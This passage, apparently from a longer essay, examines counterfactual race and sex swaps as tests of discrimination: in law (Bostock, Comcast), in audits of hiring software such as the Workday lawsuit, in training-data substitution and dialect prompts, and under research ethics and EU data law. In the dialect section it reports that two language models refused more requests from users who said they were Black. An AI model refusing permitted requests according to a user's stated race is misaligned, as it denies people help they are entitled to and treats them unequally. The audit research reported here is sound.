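In a post on Notice & Comment, a blog about law and regulation, Krishnamurthi and Salib describe two ways to construct the counterfactual. The majority changed only the employee's sex, so a man attracted to men became a woman attracted to men. The employer would have kept her, so sex made a difference. The dissent's approach changed the employee's sex but kept the employee gay, so the man became a woman attracted to women. The employer would have fired her too, so sex seems to have made no difference.

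When an employee is a gay man married to a man, neither side in a discrimination dispute can change his sex and leave everything else the same. If the spouse remains a man, changing the employee's sex also changes the employee's sexual orientation. To keep the orientation the same, the spouse's sex has to change too. The instruction to change one thing at a time doesn't help until someone decides whether to hold fixed that the employee is "married to a man" or that the employee is "gay".

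An average can hide the effect the majority identified. If an auditor tested this employer with equal numbers of all four combinations of employee's sex and spouse's sex, the employer would fire half of the men and half of the women. The average effect of the employee's sex would be zero, even though changing it while keeping the same spouse reverses every decision. The auditor would have to report results separately for employees with male spouses and employees with female spouses.

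A comparison with interracial marriage supports the majority. Suppose an employer fires anyone whose spouse is of a different race. If the test holds "married to someone of another race" fixed, a white employee and a Black employee are treated alike, so the employer passes the test. Most people would reject that result. Critics can reply that opposition to interracial marriage was part of a system of white supremacy, whereas an employer can object to gay relationships without believing that either sex is inferior. That reply depends on history and morality rather than on the counterfactual.

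Koppelman (2023) defends *Bostock* against Berman and Krishnamurthi, who argue that the Court violated basic principles of counterfactual reasoning. They would focus on the facts likely to have motivated the employer. On this view, an employer who objects to homosexuality acts because of the employee's orientation, not their sex. But such an employer has to know or assume the sexes of both partners to object to the relationship.

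Justice Alito posed the case of an employer who knows that an applicant is gay but doesn't know the applicant's sex. Changing the applicant's sex cannot affect this employer's decision. Take Care's *Sex Discrimination Behind the Veil Is Still Sex Discrimination* argues that the employer is still enforcing a stereotype about sex, because being gay means departing from the expectation that men are attracted to women and women to men. This answer may be right, but it relies on what the category means rather than on changing the applicant's sex.

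The Daily Signal's *Justice Gorsuch’s Misguided Sex Discrimination Opinion Fails Logic Test* gives the counterexample of a pool that fires a female lifeguard for refusing to wear a swimsuit top. The pool would not have fired a man for going without one, so her sex was a but-for cause of the firing. The article argues that this is still not sex discrimination, because the pool requires both men and women to cover their private parts.

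Courts still have to choose what to hold fixed. Tennessee's SB1 stops doctors from giving minors hormones to treat gender dysphoria, which is distress about a mismatch between a person's gender identity and their sex at birth. Under the law, a boy can receive testosterone for delayed puberty, but a girl can't receive it to live as a boy. Changing only the patient's sex would make her treatment lawful, unless its purpose must still be to treat gender dysphoria. The Supreme Court's majority rejected the claim of sex discrimination. *Philosophical Malpractice*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine that criticizes the claim, reports that 21 members of Yale's philosophy department had supported it in a brief and that three justices accepted it.

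### Begging the causal question

The lifeguard case also illustrates an argument in Hu's *Sex Discrimination, Normativity, and Begging the Causal Question* (2025). On most leading philosophical accounts, an employer discriminates by sex if the employee's sex caused the bad outcome in the right way. Hu argues in her summary on PhilPeople that attempts to settle whether sex was the cause beg the question.

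If the pool's rule is described as "wear a top," the pool fired a woman for something it allows men to do, but if it is described as "cover your private parts," the pool applied one rule to everyone. Choosing between these descriptions requires deciding whether a woman's bare chest is relevantly the same as a man's. That is hard to decide without already having a view about whether the rule treats women unfairly, which is the question the causal test was supposed to help settle.

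The problem is less serious when people already agree on the description. If an employer rejects every woman who applies and hires men with the same résumés, people can see what the employer is doing without a disputed theory of sex. Their agreement may still depend on a theory, as Kohler-Hausmann would say, but the test adds information because nobody knew beforehand how the employer would respond.

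In *Normative Facts and Causal Structure*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Hu argues more radically that the causal order for categories such as race and sex depends partly on moral and political facts. Many philosophers think that what causes what never depends on what is right or wrong. Hu develops her argument from a puzzle about how audits can test the causal significance of these categories.

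A simpler explanation of why morality matters in the charging example is that a moral view about the record determines which causal comparison to make, but doesn't change the facts. Whatever their view of the record, everyone can agree that prosecutors charge 80 percent of people with a record and 30 percent of people without one. Hu's stronger claim also requires that moral facts help determine what belongs to race or sex, and so which causes count as theirs. Auditors don't need to settle this debate, because they must justify what they hold fixed on either view.

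### The case for keeping a causal test

A causal test remains useful if the analyst states its moral assumptions. In the charging example, the analyst could write: "If prosecutors should treat people with the same arrest record alike, the office shows no racial gap. If they should disregard records that unequal policing produced, the office's decisions led to 100 extra charges against Black arrestees." A judge who rejects one assumption can still use the result based on the other. Opponents can also challenge the factual claims, such as the estimate of how many records came from extra stops.

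Weinberger defends counterfactual tests, arguing that investigators must first settle sociological and moral questions about what counts as a signal of race, but can then use a causal test. He considers this compatible with the view that race is socially constructed. Kohler-Hausmann would also keep audits and statistical comparisons, but she disagrees about what they measure and objects when experts present a disputed idea of fairness as a purely technical choice.

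Courts have a practical reason to use such a test, since judges have to decide cases even when people disagree about what race is or what justice requires. Eyer (2021) traces part of the law's confusion to early cases that treated disparate treatment and intentional discrimination as the same thing. A but-for test separates them, because an employee can show that her sex changed the outcome without proving what the employer consciously intended. It also gives both sides a definite question to argue about. The test may also appeal to courts outside the United States. In *Is Sexual-Orientation Discrimination a Form of Sex Discrimination?*, Hill (2020) argues that the conclusion of *Bostock* holds under Britain's Equality Act 2010.

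A workable test needs a limit on what defendants may hold fixed. Kohler-Hausmann warns that they can look after the fact for characteristics that differ by race and offer them as reasons why no white person was in a comparable position. Requiring an employer or police force to show that it used a characteristic, and had a good reason to, would prevent some of this. But it would not settle whether a characteristic it did use, such as an arrest record, was a fair basis for the decision.

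Some decisions don't suit a paired test. The number of police stops in a New York neighbourhood depends on where commanders send the department's 36,000 or so officers, which tactics they order and how they measure performance. Those commanders know the racial makeup of every neighbourhood, so nobody can show them two versions of one neighbourhood that differ only in race. A court has to examine how the department makes its decisions, as the court in *Floyd* did.

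### The Workday lawsuit

A lawsuit against Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants, raises these questions for AI. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening* (2026), the plaintiffs in the proposed class action, filed in 2023, allege that the software discriminated against Black applicants, women and people over 40. In June 2026, a federal judge also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities or illnesses by using signs such as gaps in employment. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

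Workday says the allegations are false. It says that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that they consider only qualifications, not protected traits.

Paired tests could provide evidence on the claims about race, sex and age. An expert with access to the software could submit the same application under different names, or with different graduation dates, and see whether its score or ranking changed. A consistent drop for one group would count against Workday's account. Even if the scores stayed the same, the software could disadvantage a group through a qualification that fewer of its members have. The plaintiffs would need data on real applicants to show that, and a court would have to consider whether the qualification was justified.

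To test the disability claim, the expert would have to decide which part of the application to change. Adding a statement that the applicant has a disability, without changing the work history, might have no effect if the software ignores such statements. Adding an 18-month gap in employment could reveal a penalty for gaps, but the court would still have to decide whether that penalty unlawfully excludes people who were ill, or whether Workday's customers may treat continuous employment as a qualification. Paired tests would not help decide whether California law protects applicants outside the state.

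## When changing someone's demographic attributes is permissible

Whether a swap is permissible is a separate question from whether it is coherent, and the answer depends on whom the swap might mislead or harm. Changing the name on a fictitious job application is coherent, but sending the application deceives an employer, which may be wrong. Someone who believes that nobody could have been of another race can still approve of such an audit, since it changes nobody's race.

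### "Would you have done this if he had been white?"

According to Dembroff and colleagues, an association of African American-owned media sued Comcast under a statute that guarantees everyone the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". In 2020, the US Supreme Court said that the statute directs judges to ask what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white.

Critics can object that such questions treat white people as the normal case and everyone else as a departure from it, and that they ignore history. Suppose a Black worker finds a noose hanging over his workbench, shouts at his supervisor and gets a formal warning. The supervisor asks himself whether he would have warned a white worker who shouted about the same noose, and honestly answers yes. But because of the history of lynching, a noose threatens a Black American in a way that it doesn't threaten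 the imagined white worker. Dembroff and colleagues similarly argue that changing a person's sex while keeping the same clothes changes what those clothes mean to other people.

The main reply is that the question tests the decision-maker's reasons. A police officer who asks whether she would have stopped a driver if he had been white needs to know only whether her reasons for the stop would still apply. She doesn't need to know what his life would have been like, or whether he would still be the same person. Neither race has to be the default, because an officer who let a white driver go can ask whether she would have done the same if he had been Black. In the Comcast case, the comparison with white people came from a law that Congress wrote to give Black people rights that white people already had.

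Imagining a swap can also draw attention to history. Dembroff and colleagues discuss two songs, Beyoncé's "If I Were a Boy" and Taylor Swift's "The Man", in which the singers imagine being male. Both singers are complaining about what society expects of women and excuses in men, rather than claiming that a male body by itself brings better treatment.

Lee, a law professor, proposed a counterfactual test for juries in self-defence cases where racial stereotypes might affect the verdict. The judge would ask jurors to imagine the races of the defendant and the victim switched and see whether they reach the same conclusion. If a juror thinks a white homeowner's fear of a Black teenager was reasonable, but would not think so with the races switched, a stereotype is a likely explanation.

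Switching the races can also remove a relevant fact. Suppose a Black defendant hit someone after a group of white men surrounded him and shouted racial slurs. If jurors imagine a white defendant and Black attackers shouting the same words, the slurs no longer signal the same danger, and the defendant's fear may seem less reasonable for a reason unrelated to stereotypes.

A changed answer is a reason to look more closely at a decision, but an unchanged answer doesn't show that the decision was fair. People can also be wrong about how they would have acted, a problem that audits avoid by observing their decisions.

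### Texts about real people and events

Engineers who swap demographic terms in training data sometimes alter sentences about real people. In 1955, Rosa Parks, a Black woman, refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in Alabama. If a program swaps the races, the altered sentence describes a white woman refusing to give up her seat to a Black passenger. Segregation never required white passengers to give up their seats to Black passengers, so the altered sentence falsifies the event and reverses who was wronged.

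Defenders of such swaps can say that nobody reads training data as history. The true sentence usually stays in the data, and a few false ones will hardly change what a model learns about someone as famous as Parks. Such inventions may still weaken stereotypes, as Qian and colleagues argued about their fictional King Victor.

The defence is weaker for obscure people. Language models learn facts and associations from the same text, and if a corpus has only one sentence about someone, a swapped copy makes up half of the training text about them. Counterfactual data substitution, which keeps only one version of each document, is riskier still. If it swaps half of the documents at random, the true account of an event described in only one document has a one-in-two chance of disappearing.

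Swaps can also wrong people whether or not a model ever repeats the altered text. Descendants of the victims of an atrocity have good reason to object to a text that turns the victims into the perpetrators. Swaps involving living people also risk defamation. If a program changes the religion of a man convicted of fraud but keeps his name, the new text is false about him. If it changes his name too, the new name may belong to an innocent person.

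Leaving sentences about real people unchanged preserves their demographic imbalance, which is often greatest in historical texts. Most heads of state have been men, for instance. But an engineer can reduce the imbalance by adding accurate text about women who led countries, or plainly fictional stories, without changing the facts about anyone.

### Dialects and faces

A tester who rewrites a prompt in a minority dialect may produce a caricature. For *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected more than 24,000 responses from two language models. In some prompts the user stated his race or nationality, and in others the instruction was in African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English. The models refused more requests when the user said he was Black. They refused almost no requests written in dialect, but their answers to these were more negative, especially about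 politics and religion. People who write in these dialects have an interest in knowing this, and researchers could not have discovered it by testing only standard English.

The control instruction asked for a short one-sentence response. The African American version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" and asked for "a quick lil' one-sentence response". Haq and Saldías refined their drafts with a language model, then checked them against linguists' descriptions of the dialects to limit caricature. They did not recruit native speakers because they thought freely written prompts would vary in other ways that could affect the results. They caution that their findings concern the models' responses to dialect signals, not to natural speech. "Yo" is a casual greeting and the control has no greeting, so the models may have been responding partly to the tone. Exaggerating a dialect can therefore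 weaken an experiment as well as demean the people who speak it.

Tonneau and colleagues used a language model to translate their prompts into African American English, and a native speaker then reviewed the translations. For example, "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". The researchers note that not all speakers of the dialect are Black and not all Black people speak it. Even an accurate translation would therefore promote a stereotype if the auditor presented it as the way Black people write.

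Auditors can avoid inventing anyone's speech by using text that members of the group wrote. But GPT-5.2 rarely inferred race from the real conversations that Tonneau and colleagues used. More natural cues may be weaker, which gives auditors a reason to exaggerate them.

A woman who agrees to let researchers use her photograph has not agreed to let them change her race in it, and people who know her may recognise her in the edited picture. Whoever edits it also has to decide what a Black or Asian face looks like, and may rely on a stereotype. But the edit may do her little harm if only a computer program ever processes the picture, and the test could benefit people whom face-analysis programs misclassify.

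Researchers can often avoid the problem by using generated faces, which depict nobody in particular. But the generators are trained on photographs of real people, who may not have consented to that either. For some attributes, researchers can photograph a consenting model twice. *Revisiting Ethics in Correspondence Testing* (Zschirnt, 2016) mentions a German audit that tested the effect of a headscarf in an applicant's photograph, a change that requires no digital editing.

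### Deceiving employers

Codes of research ethics generally require people to agree to take part in a study and to know what they are agreeing to. Employers who receive fictitious applications can't do either, because telling them in advance might change how they behave. Zschirnt quotes US rules that let an ethics board waive consent on four conditions:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
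2. The waiver doesn't harm their rights or welfare.
3. The researchers could not practicably do the study without it.
4. The researchers give subjects further information afterwards, where appropriate.

Frank Bovenkerk, who wrote a manual on discrimination tests for the International Labour Office, argued that hiring is not a private matter, since the law forbids discrimination in it. He added that a careful test does employers almost no harm and doesn't lure them into doing anything unusual. Riach and Rich (2004), in *Deceptive Field Experiments of Discrimination*, also cite the harm that discrimination does, the accuracy of the method and the general lack of honesty in the marketplace. The last is a poor justification, because other employers' lies don't entitle a researcher to deceive an honest one, but the first two are much stronger. Riach and Rich do not defend deceiving the testers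 themselves, who may be harmed by it. Written audits avoid that problem because they don't send anyone to apply in person.

Swedish reviewers objected to hiring audits in the 1990s. Rolf Nygren, a law professor on the research council's ethics committee, recommended rejecting two proposals because the audits could damage employers' reputations and finances. Norwegian researchers expected the same answer and didn't apply for funding. Swedish boards later changed their position, and three Swedish audits appeared in 2007, all of which found discrimination against minority applicants. Norway's ethics committee approved an audit in 2009 on the condition that the researchers test only the early stage of hiring, record nothing about individual recruiters, and get informed consent for any follow-up interviews.

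Nygren's objection is much weaker when researchers report only averages than when they study particular companies. About one of the 23 companies that Kline and colleagues identified may have been included by mistake, so publishing all the names could damage the reputation of a company that had done nothing wrong. Keeping the names secret would protect the other 22.

Audits also take up recruiters' time. According to Zschirnt, researchers usually send each employer only two or three applications and quickly decline any interviews so that genuine applicants don't lose their places. Kline and colleagues' audit was much larger, with roughly 84,000 applications. If recruiters had spent two minutes on each, they would have spent about 2,800 hours in total, or 26 hours per company. Employers also contacted the fictitious applicants about 20,000 times. That is a modest burden for large companies,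 especially given what the audit revealed about them.

*Proposing a Compensation Requirement for Audit Studies* (Butler and Desposato, 2022) suggests that researchers donate money or time to the communities their audits may affect. Researchers would register the donation in advance and later provide evidence that they made it. The cost would discourage unnecessarily large studies, but it could also discourage useful large ones, because small audits can miss gaps that matter to job seekers.

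*On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* notes that current ethics codes require researchers to debrief people they have deceived and let them withdraw their data. Many auditors do neither. A German team argued that telling employers afterwards would not help minority applicants, could make future audits harder and might cause trouble for individual recruiters. Letting employers withdraw their data could also make discrimination seem rarer than it is, because those who discriminated would probably be the most likely to withdraw.

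Auditors have to avoid harming bystanders too. In a British audit, researchers invented house numbers higher than any on the street, because employers sometimes run credit checks, which could have involved real residents. German employers expect copies of school certificates, so auditors there have to invent those. Lawyers advised them that this was not forgery if each document was recognisably a photocopy and nobody presented it as an original.

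Gaddis and Crabtree (2021), in *Sending politicians fake emails is sometimes necessary*, defended audits of politicians after British members of parliament complained about emails from fictional constituents. Ethics reviewers disagree about such studies. *Ethics Audits in Cross-National Research* (2022) describes one design that received three different ethical evaluations when researchers proposed it in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and the United Kingdom.

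Crabtree and Dhima argue in *Auditing ethics* that anyone who objects to an audit must also consider the benefits of studying discrimination in other ways. Sometimes a less deceptive experiment is possible. Landgrave (2021) designed one for state legislators' offices, after noting that earlier audits had misled officials about who was writing and why, and had asked them to do unnecessary work.

Testing software directly usually avoids deceiving people. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), which discusses security research, considers deceiving machines less troubling than deceiving people, unless deceiving the machine indirectly deceives people. A researcher who runs invented résumés through her own copy of a hiring program deceives nobody. If she sends them to a company that uses the program, she deceives the company, and her fictitious applicants may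 push real ones off the shortlist.

### EU law on sensitive data

An auditor who invents applicants also chooses their ethnicity, but a company testing how its software treats real applicants may need to find out theirs. EU law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the organisations that develop them, so that they could detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a broader exception. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. These organisations may process sensitive data only when strictly necessary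 to address biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Everyone who relies on the exception must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
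3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

This provision permits the newly covered organisations to use the data but does not require them to look for bias. In January 2026, while the change was still a proposal, EU data protection authorities recommended limiting the exception to what was strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review.

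Under the first condition, a company can't rely on the exception to use real applicants' ethnicity to test for a particular bias if invented matched pairs are enough for that test. The company can also keep the pairs and rerun them whenever the software changes, whereas it has to delete real sensitive data. An outside auditor can use the pairs too, while the fourth condition, read literally, would deny that auditor access to the real data.

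Invented pairs can't replace real data when the bias is indirect. Suppose a bank's program rejects everyone who has moved house in the past two years. Changing the names on 5,000 invented applications would change no decisions. But if 10 percent of majority applicants and 25 percent of applicants from an ethnic minority had moved recently, the rule would reject the minority applicants 15 percentage points more often. The bank would need data about real people to discover this, because synthetic data would show the gap only if whoever created it already knew how often each group moved.

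The Digital Omnibus also bans certain AI systems that create or alter realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban doesn't cover testers who change a person's apparent race in an ordinary portrait, but a photograph of an identifiable person is still personal data.

### Conditions for each kind of swap

Imagining that someone's race or sex were different is a fair way to challenge a decision if the person asking says what else would change with it. Kasirzadeh and Smart similarly ask designers to state the value judgments behind their counterfactuals. A discrimination complaint should be investigated further even if the decision-maker sincerely says that a white person would have been treated the same way.

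Engineers may swap demographic terms in a text if the new version would not mislead readers about a real person or event. When a test requires an altered historical passage, the tester should label it as altered and keep it out of training data.

When prompts are in a dialect, native speakers of that dialect should write or check them, and auditors should report the results as effects of the dialect, not of race. Before changing the apparent race of a real person's face, researchers should get the person's consent for that specific change. If they can't get consent, they should use a generated face.

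Researchers should deceive employers only when a less deceptive study could not answer the question. They should send no more applications than they need to detect a gap that matters, and decline interviews promptly. Before naming a company, they should have strong evidence against that company in particular and give it a chance to respond.
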